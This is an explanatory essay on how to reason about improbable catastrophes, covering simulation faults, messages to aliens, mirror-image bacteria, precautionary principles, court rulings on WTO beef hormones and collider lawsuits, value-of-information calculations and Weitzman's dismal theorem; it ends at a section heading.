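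To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that nature does something no computer could do. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted in Skeptophilia's *The incomplete algorithm* (2025), objects that they assume this. Nobody has measured a quantity that provably can't be computed, and the known theoretical examples all involve something infinite, such as an infinite number of atoms. Wolpert assumes the opposite, that a computer could reproduce any physical process we can observe. Nobody has proved that either, but it shows that Faizal and colleagues' conclusion depends on what one assumes about physics and does not follow from Gödel's theorem.

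So the proof fails, and premise 1 still holds for a fault in the simulation. This hardly matters in practice, because nobody's decisions depended on the proof.

### Signals to aliens

Ng's example of radio waves that lead aliens to Earth combines ordinary broadcasts with deliberate signals. Ordinary broadcasts leak into space in all directions and soon become very faint, but a few people have also sent powerful signals to particular stars. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away, so a reply would take at least 50,000 years. In 2017 the organisation METI International sent one towards a star only about 12 light years away, and a reply could arrive in the early 2040s.

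Nobody has detected another civilisation, let alone been attacked by one, so there is no base rate for alien attacks. The laws of physics allow aliens to receive a signal and send a spacecraft, but even a journey of 12 light years would take more than a century at a tenth of the speed of light.

The physicist Stephen Hawking was among those who warned against attracting the attention of other civilisations. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so any civilisation we contact is likely to be much older than ours and may be much more powerful. Nobody can take back a message once it is sent. In 2015 a group of scientists and others, including Elon Musk, signed a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages, because they thought a handful of enthusiasts should not make that decision for everybody.

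Douglas Vakoch, the president of METI International, replies that aliens advanced enough to reach us could probably detect us already. Oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere has been a sign of life for around two billion years. That is a fair point, but oxygen reveals only life, and a powerful signal would also reveal technology. Supporters of sending messages also hope to learn from the aliens, and some point out that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody will hear anything.

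In Naudé's game, staying silent is the best choice because a friendly reply has no value. If a reply might contain knowledge that saves us from another disaster, the best choice depends on whether helpful aliens are more likely than hostile ones. We have no evidence about that, so the possible benefits and harms nearly cancel out.

There is still a modest case for waiting before deliberately sending any more messages. We would lose very little by waiting, because we can always send one later, and astronomers may learn more in the meantime, for example by finding signs of life on nearby planets or by continuing to find none. Switching off every powerful transmitter would be harder to justify, because astronomers use radar to measure the orbits of asteroids. Complete silence would weaken our protection against a known danger to avoid one that may not exist.

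### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one or found one in nature, so there is no record of harm and no base rate.

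In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror cells, which some of them had previously hoped to create. Their article, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024), came with a technical report of about 300 pages.

They described in detail how mirror bacteria might cause a disaster. To fight an infection, the immune system has to recognise molecules by their shape. It also uses enzymes to cut up a microbe's proteins, then displays the pieces to other immune cells. These enzymes fit proteins of the usual handedness and would hardly cut mirror proteins, so the body might respond weakly or too late. Many animals and plants could be vulnerable for similar reasons. Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest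 them.

Mirror bacteria might not starve, even though most of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. Some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, and ordinary *E. coli* can live on them. A mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium would need little more than light, carbon dioxide and minerals. If mirror bacteria spread through soil and water, it might be impossible to get rid of them.

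Each of these steps could be wrong. Mirror bacteria might grow too slowly to cause an infection, or some immune defences might work better than expected. But scientists can test many of the steps without making a living mirror cell, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins made in the laboratory. The results could make the danger look larger or smaller. There is also time for these tests, since the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

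For now, avoiding the danger requires only that nobody build mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Mirror molecules could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make many of them without mirror bacteria. Banning the bacteria would mean giving up a cheaper way to manufacture such drugs and some knowledge about the origin of life. These losses are real, but far less serious than an infection that could spread through most of the living world. Nobody has described an equally plausible way that not making mirror bacteria would lead to a comparable disaster.

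The warning quickly had an effect. In February 2025, at a meeting marking fifty years since the conference on genetically modified DNA, many participants supported a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Institut Pasteur in Paris held a conference on mirror life in June. Later that year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution.

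Much of the remaining disagreement is about which research should stop. Mirror enzymes and mirror DNA are harmless by themselves and useful in research, but they are steps towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror enzymes, has argued that the distant prospect of mirror cells should not stop work on mirror molecules.

### What separates the cases

Neither a track record nor the size of the stakes can distinguish the hazards that deserve effort from those that don't. Mirror bacteria have no more of a track record than hostile aliens, and a fatal bug in a simulation would be at least as bad as any other hazard here.

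Mirror bacteria differ from the simulation bug because scientists have described a mechanism for the disaster and can check each step. Evidence for those steps gives us reason to think the disaster is more likely than a bare possibility, and the mechanism also suggests how to prevent it. If mirror bacteria are dangerous because they escape the immune system, then not making them clearly reduces the risk, whereas if a bug might destroy the universe for some unknown reason, any action could trigger it.

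A mechanism isn't always enough, however. Greene describes one for a shutdown, but it depends on the motives of beings we know nothing about, and different guesses about those motives lead to opposite advice. How much effort a hazard deserves also depends on the proposed action. The same slight worry about aliens may justify putting off a message, but not switching off the radar that tracks asteroids.

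| Hazard | Has it happened? | Base rate? | Mechanism consistent with known science? | Could evidence change the estimate? | Action without an equal opposing possibility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Yes, many times | Yes, for each size | Yes, and well tested | Yes, often within weeks | Yes: search for asteroids; deflection has some risk of misuse |
| Fault in a simulation | Unknown, and perhaps unknowable | No | No, because the computer is outside known science | Hardly | No |
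| Deliberate shutdown of a simulation | Not to us | No | Only guesses about the simulators' motives | Hardly | None that is clear |
| Attack by aliens who hear us | No known case | No | Physically possible, but no evidence of any aliens | Yes, but slowly | Perhaps: delay deliberate messages |
| Mirror-image bacteria | No | No | Yes, in detail, but partly untested | Yes, through laboratory tests that need no living mirror cell | Yes: do not make them |

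## Burden of proof, precautionary rules and legal tests

When nobody can say how likely C is, people often argue about who has the burden of proof. Those who fear C ask the sceptics to prove that it won't happen, and the sceptics ask for proof that it will. If neither side can prove its case, the decision goes against the side that had the burden of proof.

### Russell's teapot

An *appeal to ignorance* is an argument that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell mocked the first kind in a 1952 essay. If he claimed that a china teapot too small for any telescope to detect was orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars, he wrote, nobody could prove him wrong. But if he added that people therefore had no right to doubt him, they would rightly think he was talking nonsense.

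The mere possibility argument isn't quite this fallacy, because its defenders say only that C has some chance of happening. But Russell could have said that about his teapot too. We can't tell how likely the teapot is from our inability to disprove it, and the same is true of C.

Russell's teapot example leaves out the consequences of being wrong. If we wrongly deny that the teapot exists, nobody gets hurt, so we can safely leave the burden of proof with whoever claims it exists. When a mistaken denial could kill people, it is less obvious that whoever raises the alarm should have to prove the danger is real.

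### Unequal costs of error

A burden of proof is a rule for what to do when the evidence doesn't settle a question. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, so the defendant is acquitted if there is reasonable doubt. An acquittal is a decision about what to do and doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. The decision depends partly on how bad it would be to convict an innocent person or to free a guilty one.

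*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Huw Price, 2023) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on two institutions that treat mistakes in opposite ways. Emergency rooms try hard not to send home anyone who is having a heart attack, even though many of the patients they treat as possible cases will turn out to be fine, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people escape to avoid convicting innocent ones.

The same calculation can justify both policies. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *K* the harm done by acting when it isn't, and *L* the harm done by failing to act when it is. Acting has the lower expected cost if:

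*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*)

If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as keeping a healthy patient in for tests, the hospital should keep in anyone with more than a 1% chance of having one. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

When C is human extinction, *L* is at least 8 billion lives. If taking a precaution needlessly does as much harm as one death, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of C is above about 1 in 8 billion, assuming it would work. If it does as much harm as a million deaths, perhaps because it delays new medicines, the threshold rises to about 1 in 8,000. So when a catastrophe would do far more harm than the precaution, this can justify acting on a very small probability. But the threshold is never zero, and it depends on the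 harm done by the precaution as well as the size of the catastrophe.

### "Big bang, low bar"

Price, a philosopher who was academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, suggested the slogan "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He wanted the slogan to be as well known as "correlation is not causation". He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price objected that the editors had dismissed a warning from leading scientists without the expertise or the very high certainty needed to do so. He did not argue that the doomsday was likely.

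His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the elastic seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had predicted a catastrophe six months earlier, and on the day before the launch they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation not to launch, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

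After the Challenger accident, NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, reported that the engineers he asked put the risk at about 1 in 100.

We can scale the managers' target up to the whole of humanity. A 1 in 100,000 chance of seven deaths is 0.00007 expected deaths. For 8 billion people to face the same number of expected deaths, the probability of extinction would have to be:

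0.00007 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁵

That limit is about 1 in 114 trillion per launch. It is close to the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year that Kent derived from British rules on nuclear waste, although per-launch and per-year limits are not directly comparable.

Price himself uses a much looser benchmark. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. For a population of 8 billion, that risk amounts to 800 expected deaths, about 11 million times as many as NASA's target allowed.

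The benchmark is also a risk *per flight*. Airlines make over 36 million flights a year, so even at this rate there are several accidents a year, and aviation survives them because each one destroys a single aircraft. If anyone did something with a 1 in 10 million chance of ending the world as often as airlines fly, the world would probably end within a few months. So before applying the benchmark to another activity, we have to decide what unit of that activity is equivalent to a flight.

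### How low can the bar go?

If we know only that C's probability is above zero, we don't know whether it meets even a threshold of 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. A hazard with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would fall short by a factor of nearly a million, although nobody could prove it impossible. So Price's principle does not support the mere possibility argument.

It could come close to doing so if sceptics had to *prove* that a hazard fell below the bar. As Kent's limit showed, no safety argument can establish such a low probability on its own, because the argument might contain a mistake. Sceptics would therefore fail to meet that burden for almost any hazard, including Ng's aliens.

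Price's rules of thumb for new risks help with this problem. They include listening to experts, as far as we can tell who they are, and not distrusting them just because their message is unwelcome. He also warns that people with something to lose will attack the character and motives of anyone who raises an alarm. On this approach, the low bar applies when somebody with relevant knowledge gives a warning. The Thiokol engineers easily met this condition, since they had designed the part they expected to fail.

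An expert's warning is evidence of a danger because experts are more likely to give one when the danger is real. But an honest expert would say "I can't rule it out" about almost anything, so we learn almost nothing from it about whether the danger is real.

Listening to experts also helps with Pascal's mugging. If the bar falls as the stakes rise, a mugger can apparently clear it by naming a big enough number. But that doesn't make him an expert, and nobody with relevant knowledge supports his story. The slogan "big bang, low bar" leaves out this requirement for evidence, so someone who remembered only the slogan would still have trouble refusing the mugger.

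Price adds that even when there are experts on both sides, those who dismiss a catastrophe need a much stronger case than those who take it seriously. He thinks anyone who finds this unfair has misunderstood risk management. The higher standard is reasonable if taking a risk seriously means reading and checking the arguments, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It is less reasonable if taking the risk seriously means banning something useful, because *K* is then much larger. Price mainly recommended that people working on AI's immediate risks and people working on its long-term risks stop treating each other as rivals, and he did not ask for a ban.

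### Precautionary principles

Governments faced the same problem with pollution and new chemicals, where waiting for proof of harm often meant waiting until the harm was done. Many of them adopted a *precautionary principle*, which permits or requires protective action before the science is settled. There are many versions, and Perez, in *Precautionary Governance and the Limits of Scientific Knowledge*, divides the principle into three parts:

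- a *harm condition*, which specifies how serious the threat has to be
- a *knowledge condition*, which specifies how much evidence there has to be
- a *remedy*, which specifies what to do if both conditions hold

In the best-known version, from the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, the harm condition is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage". Where such a threat exists, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but doesn't make it a reason to act. A government could accept the Rio principle and still ignore C because it judged the evidence for C to be poor rather than merely incomplete.

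The Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 conference in the United States, calls for precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established how it causes harm. It also puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponents, but it doesn't specify what they have to prove. If they had to prove that no harm is possible, nobody could meet the burden.

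Perez argues that all three parts are too vague to guide a decision. Every death is irreversible, so "irreversible damage" covers any threat to human health. Spending on prevention can be irreversible too, for instance if a power company scraps its coal-fired turbines over a danger that turns out to be imaginary. Wanting to avoid irreversible losses can therefore justify either acting now or waiting to learn more. "Lack of full certainty" applies to nearly every decision a regulator makes, and the remedy could be anything from a change in research funding to a complete ban. Perez concludes that these questions have no expert answer, and that the public should help settle them through politics.

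He is probably right that no formula could replace political judgment about how much risk is tolerable, but some knowledge conditions can still be shown not to work.

### Does precaution forbid itself?

The philosopher Neil Manson examined the version with the weakest possible knowledge condition, which he calls the *catastrophe principle*. Under this principle, we should prevent any activity that could possibly lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the catastrophe is. This is the mere possibility argument stated as a rule. Manson objects that preventing the activity could possibly lead to a catastrophe too.

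The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection to strong precautionary principles in general. As Perez quotes him, "it is not possible to take precautions against all" risks. For example, banning the insecticide DDT protects wildlife but may expose more people to malaria. If every risk is a reason to avoid an option, Sunstein argues, such a principle forbids action, inaction and everything in between.

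This charge succeeds against the catastrophe principle. Suppose we are deciding whether to run a collider. Nobody can prove that running it won't lead to a catastrophe, so the principle forbids running it. But giving up its results could also lead to a catastrophe, so the principle also forbids not running it, and we have to do one or the other.

One possible solution is to apply the precautionary principle only to actions, not to failures to act. The collider would then have to stay off. But many precautions are themselves actions, such as deflecting an asteroid or spraying an insecticide during an epidemic. The principle would forbid these because they might go wrong, even when doing nothing was far more dangerous.

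A better solution is a stronger knowledge condition. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses a version of the precautionary principle that applies only when there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could lead to catastrophe. Making mirror-image bacteria meets this condition and *not* making them doesn't, so the principle forbids only the first option and Sunstein's charge fails.

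It can still succeed when both options have a plausible mechanism for disaster. Steel responds by requiring consistency, so a precaution is acceptable only if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also condemn it. If a precaution fails this test, we can look for a different one or make the principle more demanding. When several pass, we should prefer the ones that cost less.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. He thinks this is reasonable only when we have no reliable probabilities, we care little about what we could gain beyond the worst outcome of the cautious option, and the other options have outcomes we could not accept. He also requires that the threats be realistic. Without this condition, the worst outcome of every option would be the end of the world, and the rule could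 not help us choose.

| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, and put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead |
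| Catastrophe principle | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Prevent the activity |
| Steel's version | Catastrophe | Scientifically plausible mechanism | Restrict the activity, if the same rule does not condemn the restriction |
| Gardiner's version | Outcomes that nobody could accept | No reliable probabilities, but a realistic threat | Choose the option with the least bad worst outcome |

Sunstein accepts some precaution. He agrees that it can be worth spending money to keep the option of avoiding an irreversible loss, and that the right amount depends on how large and how likely the loss is. Setting that amount therefore requires an estimate of how likely C is, which the catastrophe principle was meant to avoid.

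### Hormones in beef

Courts and regulators have had to decide in real disputes how much must be known about a risk to justify acting on it. In the 1980s the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained that the ban broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which require food safety measures to be based on a risk assessment. The case reached the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, which ruled in January 1998.

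The treaty defines a risk assessment as an evaluation of the "potential" for harmful effects. The panel that first heard the case had treated "potential" as another word for "probability". The Appellate Body disagreed, because "potential" means that something is possible, while "probability" suggests a higher likelihood.

Science can never provide absolute certainty that a substance will *never* harm anybody, so some uncertainty always remains in theory. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this "theoretical uncertainty" is not the kind of risk that a government has to assess, so a country can't ban a substance merely because it can't prove the substance safe.

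The WTO tribunal also refused to set a minimum size for the risk, so a government may act on a very small one. The government may follow a minority of qualified scientists, particularly when the danger is to life. It may also consider conditions outside the laboratory, including whether farmers can be trusted to use the hormones properly.

Europe lost anyway, because its studies did not show that the hormone traces left in meat from treated cattle were dangerous. Several concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good practice. Others showed that hormones of this kind could cause cancer, but had not looked at the traces in meat.

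One expert, Dr Lucier, did estimate the specific risk. He thought that of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating such meat. The Appellate Body noted that this could mean up to 371 cases among the 371 million people then living in the European Union, or about half that if only women were at risk. It gave the estimate little weight because of the evidence behind it, not because the risk was too small. Lucier had not based the estimate on research into hormone residues in meat, and the studies that had examined those residues reached the opposite conclusion.

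The panel had placed the burden of proof on Europe to show that its ban rested on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body held that the United States and Canada first had to present a credible case that the ban did not rest on one, and found that they had done so.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

The European Union won a similar dispute in its own courts. It had banned several antibiotics as animal feed additives for fear that they would breed resistant bacteria that could spread to people. Pfizer, which made one of the additives, challenged the ban in Case T-13/99. The Court of First Instance (2002), then the EU's second-highest court, upheld the ban, according to a press release.

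The judges required some evidence of a risk, but not proof, before authorities take preventive measures. *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the court's case law, quotes their statement that a risk assessment need not provide "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real. Otherwise governments could act only after people had been harmed. But the judges also said a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Authorities first have to assess how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

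Between these two limits, the court required enough scientific evidence to support the suspicion, but not necessarily to prove it. The ban on antibiotics met that standard, while a ban on radio broadcasts to stop aliens from finding us presumably would not.

### An American rule on remote catastrophes

An American regulation dealt with improbable catastrophes. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead with them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, issued detailed rules for these descriptions. An agency that wanted to proceed without important information had to include a "worst case analysis" and say how probable the worst case was.

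Agencies and businesses complained about this requirement. In 1983 the Council proposed that agencies should have to follow it only when the probability of harm passed an initial threshold. Critics replied that this would weaken the study of improbable disasters, where worst case analysis mattered most, and the Council withdrew the proposal the following year.

The Council eventually replaced the probability threshold with a standard of evidence (Federal Register, 1986). Agencies had to consider catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low", as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it was not based on "pure conjecture" and stayed within reason. The Council dropped the worst case requirement because it thought the requirement could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune, so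 there is no obvious place to stop.

A standard like this could reward ignorance, because there is no credible evidence about a danger that nobody has studied. The rule reduced that problem by requiring agencies to obtain missing information that was essential to the choice, unless the cost was exorbitant. If they couldn't get it, they had to say so, explain why it mattered and summarise the existing evidence, including responsible minority views. Agencies did not have to state a probability, although the Council encouraged them to if they had reliable figures.

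The rule is no longer in force. In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its regulations under the Act, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The Council acted because President Trump had revoked the order telling it to issue binding rules, and it concluded that it had no authority to issue them without such an order, rather than because it had changed its mind about catastrophes. The Act itself still applies, and agencies now follow their own procedures.

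All three standards require scientific evidence about the particular danger. Bare possibility does not justify acting on a danger, or even analysing it, under any of them, and none sets a minimum probability. A threat to all of humanity would need some credible evidence, just as a threat to a river would. Under Price's principle, by contrast, the threshold keeps falling as the stakes rise.

The stakes still matter once there is *some* evidence. The WTO's tribunal was more willing to let governments rely on a minority of scientists when lives were in danger, and in the same ruling it recognised that responsible governments often act cautiously when the harm would be irreversible. A sensible rule for C could likewise always require some evidence, but less of it for a worse catastrophe. This would respond to the objection that a much weaker suspicion ought to be enough when everyone might die.

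### Colliders in court

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider asked several courts to stop it. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii, arguing that the American agencies helping to build the collider had not properly studied its environmental effects. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had too small a part in the project for the law requiring such studies to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, partly because a speculative fear of future harm did not give anyone the right to sue. Neither court had to decide whether the physicists' safety arguments were sound.

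In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to stop the collider. In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected another complaint because the woman who brought it had not given a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. The court held that a general distrust of physics was not enough, and that she had to give such an account even though the feared harm was enormous. Otherwise, it reasoned, people could stop any research by thinking up a suitable warning.

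American judges have not always been so demanding. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) cites a 1946 case in which coal mining might have made the ground sink under a railway. The appeals court wrote that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would forbid almost everything, but the danger of tunnels under railways is well understood. In 1997, by contrast, a court weighed estimated costs and probabilities before refusing to stop the launch of Cassini, a space probe carrying 32.8 kg of plutonium.

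Johnson doubts that judges can rely on such estimates when the danger comes from an experiment at the frontier of physics. Ord and colleagues had already pointed out that the estimates may contain mistakes. Johnson adds that the people who understand the experiment well enough to assess it usually work on it or know people who do, and that the assessment may depend on facts the experiment is meant to discover, such as whether space has extra dimensions.

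The history of the black hole question gives these doubts some support. In 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, other physicists showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. CERN then relied on Hawking radiation to argue that any black holes would evaporate. After a respected physicist questioned that theory in 2004, CERN commissioned the work that led to the white dwarf argument. John Ellis, who co-wrote CERN's safety review, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion".

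Some physicists answered the critics with a reductio like Ng's. Nima Arkani-Hamed told *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule chance the collider might make dragons that would eat us, because quantum mechanics gives almost anything some tiny probability. Johnson calls this a straw man. The critics had a specific worry about black holes, based on published theories about the energies that the LHC would reach, and were not relying on the fact that anything is possible. He points out that a tobacco company could just as well answer warnings about cancer by saying that a cigarette might turn into dynamite.

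Johnson proposes that judges assess the people and the reasoning instead of trying to check the physics. Judges would ask whether the experts' careers depended on the answer, how their community treated dissent, and whether the safety argument was simple or relied on many judgment calls. Complexity matters because bias couldn't make anyone believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but it can affect the many choices about assumptions and data in a long argument.

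Judges would also compare what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say about other risks. Johnson's example is the physicist Lisa Randall. In one book, she wrote that the danger from black holes at the LHC was small enough to ignore, but also warned that financial experts had ignored unlikely events, had conflicts of interest and had made assumptions that turned out to be wrong. Randall admitted that she did not quite know how to deal with the limits of relying on experts.

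These questions would help a judge decide how far to trust a safety argument, but not how dangerous the experiment was. In Ord and colleagues' terms, evidence of bias raises P(not-A), the chance that the argument is flawed, but not P(X | not-A), the chance of disaster if it is. CERN's physicists would have had the same career interests however implausible the feared disaster was. To find out how plausible it was, a judge would still have to ask the critics how it was supposed to happen and examine the physics.

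## Investigating a risk and paying to prevent it

Examining a collider's physics costs far less than banning the collider, so a suspicion too weak to justify a ban may still justify an examination. Decision theorists judge whether an examination is worthwhile by its *value of information*, which is how much better off we can expect to be if we learn something before deciding than if we decide now.

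### What a study is worth

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a $10 billion programme would prevent it. Scientists could first study the hazard for $1 million. There is a 1% chance they will find that the disaster has a 1% probability. Otherwise they will find that its probability is practically zero.

Before the study, the probability of the disaster is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is $10 trillion × 0.0001, or $1 billion, so spending $10 billion on prevention would be a mistake.

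If we pay for the study, there is a 99% chance that we drop the matter and lose only $1 million. But if the scientists get the alarming result, the expected loss rises to 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The programme is then worth $90 billion more than it costs. A 1% chance of gaining $90 billion is worth $900 million, or 900 times the price of the study.

The study stops being worthwhile when the chance of the alarming finding, multiplied by $90 billion, is less than $1 million. The threshold is a chance of about 1 in 90,000, which corresponds to a disaster probability of about 1 in 9 million. To justify prevention without a study, the disaster probability would have to be at least 1 in 1,000. In this example, then, a hazard can be worth studying even if it is about 9,000 times less likely than it would have to be to justify prevention without a study.

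This doesn't make the mere possibility argument work, because we still need some reason to think the chance of an alarming finding is above 1 in 90,000. A fairly weak reason might be enough.

The study is valuable only because it might change what we do. If the disaster would cost only $500 billion, even the alarming finding would imply an expected loss of just $5 billion. We would still not pay for the programme, so the study would be useless for this decision. If instead the programme cost only $500 million, we would buy it without a study, because the expected loss is $1 billion. The study would then be valuable because it would probably show that we could keep our $500 million.

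### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes *risk neutrality*, which means treating a 1% chance of losing $100 as exactly as bad as losing $1 for certain. Most people are more cautious about large losses, which is why they buy insurance. If we regard the $10 trillion disaster as more than ten times as bad as its cost suggests, we should pay for the programme even without a study. But the study is then worth even more, about $9.9 billion, because it has a 99% chance of saving us the cost of the programme. So caution is a reason to do the study first, as long as it doesn't delay prevention for too long.

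The study also has to be reliable. If the scientists would miss a real danger half the time, the study's value falls by half, to $450 million. False alarms can reduce its value even more. Suppose the scientists always detect a real danger but also raise the alarm in 10% of harmless cases. Out of 1,000 hazards like this one, 10 would be dangerous, and the scientists would raise the alarm about those 10 and 99 harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is only about 9%, and the expected loss is about $9.2 billion. That is less than the programme costs, so the alarm would not justify paying for prevention, and the study would be useful only as a reason to do a better one. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the study would still be worth about $800 million.

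A "practically zero" probability also has to be small enough for the size of the possible loss. With a remaining probability of one in a billion, the expected loss in this example is only $10,000, but for human extinction it would be eight deaths.

Finally, we need time to act on the result. If there is only a 10% chance that the result will come in time, the study is worth $90 million, which is still a bargain. If the result is certain to come too late, the study is worth nothing. Climate change is a difficult case because by the time we learn that the warming will be disastrous, it may be too late to prevent it. The economist Martin Weitzman explains in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that we can wait and see with a pollutant such as ozone, which soon leaves the air. But about 70% of any carbon dioxide we add is still in the atmosphere after ten years, 35% after a century and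 20% after a thousand years.

### Choosing what to study

People can think up hazards much faster than anyone can study them. Studying a million hazards at $1 million each would cost $1 trillion. If one of them turned out to be like the dangerous case above, we would gain only $90 billion. We would also run out of qualified scientists long before we had studied them all.

Somebody therefore has to rank the candidates before the studies begin. Suppose an expert can check a candidate in an afternoon for $1,000, and that these checks rule out 99.9% of the harmless ones and never rule out a dangerous one. Checking a million candidates would cost $1 billion, and studying the remaining thousand or so would cost another $1 billion, which is worth spending for a $90 billion gain. But checking a billion candidates would cost $1 trillion, which is too expensive, so we need some way to shorten the list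 that costs almost nothing.

One way to screen proposed hazards is to ask whoever proposes one why they picked it. Hearsay would be enough of a reason, as with Yudkowsky's detective, but most invented hazards fail this test because nobody has any reason to single them out.

Another is to ask whether any result would change what we do, which rules out studying a fault in a simulated universe.

An expert can then spend an afternoon looking for a mechanism, a base rate, or evidence that something similar has already happened in nature. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, did this for two of the "nightmare scenarios" that he thought might be as bad as extreme climate change. The first was that genes from genetically modified crops would escape and wreck wild ecosystems. Weitzman thought this implausible because wild plants have survived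 millions of years of competition among natural mutations, and a plant designed to suit farmers is unlikely to outcompete them. The second was the impact of an asteroid of a size that hits the Earth once in 100 million years. The chance of one hitting in the next two centuries is 1 in 500,000. Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming of more than 20°C at about 1%, which is 5,000 times as high (he rounded this to 10,000).

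He admitted that the comparison might be little more than raw intuition, and he called his temperature estimates "unbelievably crude". His argument about crops also depends on natural mutations being similar enough to the changes engineers make, just as the argument from cosmic rays depends on their collisions being similar enough to those in a collider. But a first ranking can still be correct despite large errors when the hazards differ by a factor of thousands.

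Hazards are harder to rank when we have only upper bounds on their probability. Ensia's *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios* reports that the bounds on the chance of a collider making a dangerous strangelet range from 2 in a billion to 2 in 100,000, and concludes that the chance might as well be zero. The highest bound is 10,000 times the lowest because the physicists made different assumptions. If we ranked hazards by their upper bounds, the ones we knew least about would tend to come first.

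### The dismal theorem

Weitzman argued that for some hazards the standard calculation of expected loss has no finite answer, which would prevent us from ranking them by expected loss. He called this result the *dismal theorem*.

Whether the expected loss is finite depends on how quickly losses become less likely as they get worse. If a loss ten times as bad is always a twentieth as likely, each tenfold step adds half as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total is finite. But if it is always a fifth as likely, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the total has no limit. Statisticians say that a distribution has a *fat tail* when extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly.

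Weitzman attributes fat tails to the limited experience from which we estimate probabilities. If we know that temperatures follow a bell curve and how wide the curve is, extreme temperatures are extraordinarily unlikely. But if we have to estimate the width from a few observations, the true curve may be much wider than we think, and allowing for this makes the extremes far more likely. More data would help, but past data contain hardly any extreme events, so we learn about them very slowly.

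He combined this with a standard assumption about risk aversion, that losing a dollar hurts people more when they have less to spend. With a risk aversion of 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone who has half as much, and with a risk aversion of 4, sixteen times as much. The value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so a dollar set aside for people in the worst futures, who would be extremely poor, would be immensely valuable. If those futures are likely enough, the expected value of that dollar is infinite, and society should give up everything it has to protect itself.

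Weitzman didn't believe that conclusion. To get a finite answer, he put a limit on how bad the end of civilisation could be, much as governments put a finite value on saving a life. But nobody knows where to set the limit, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. He wanted economists to admit that their calculations about climate change were much less precise than they looked.

### Nordhaus's reply

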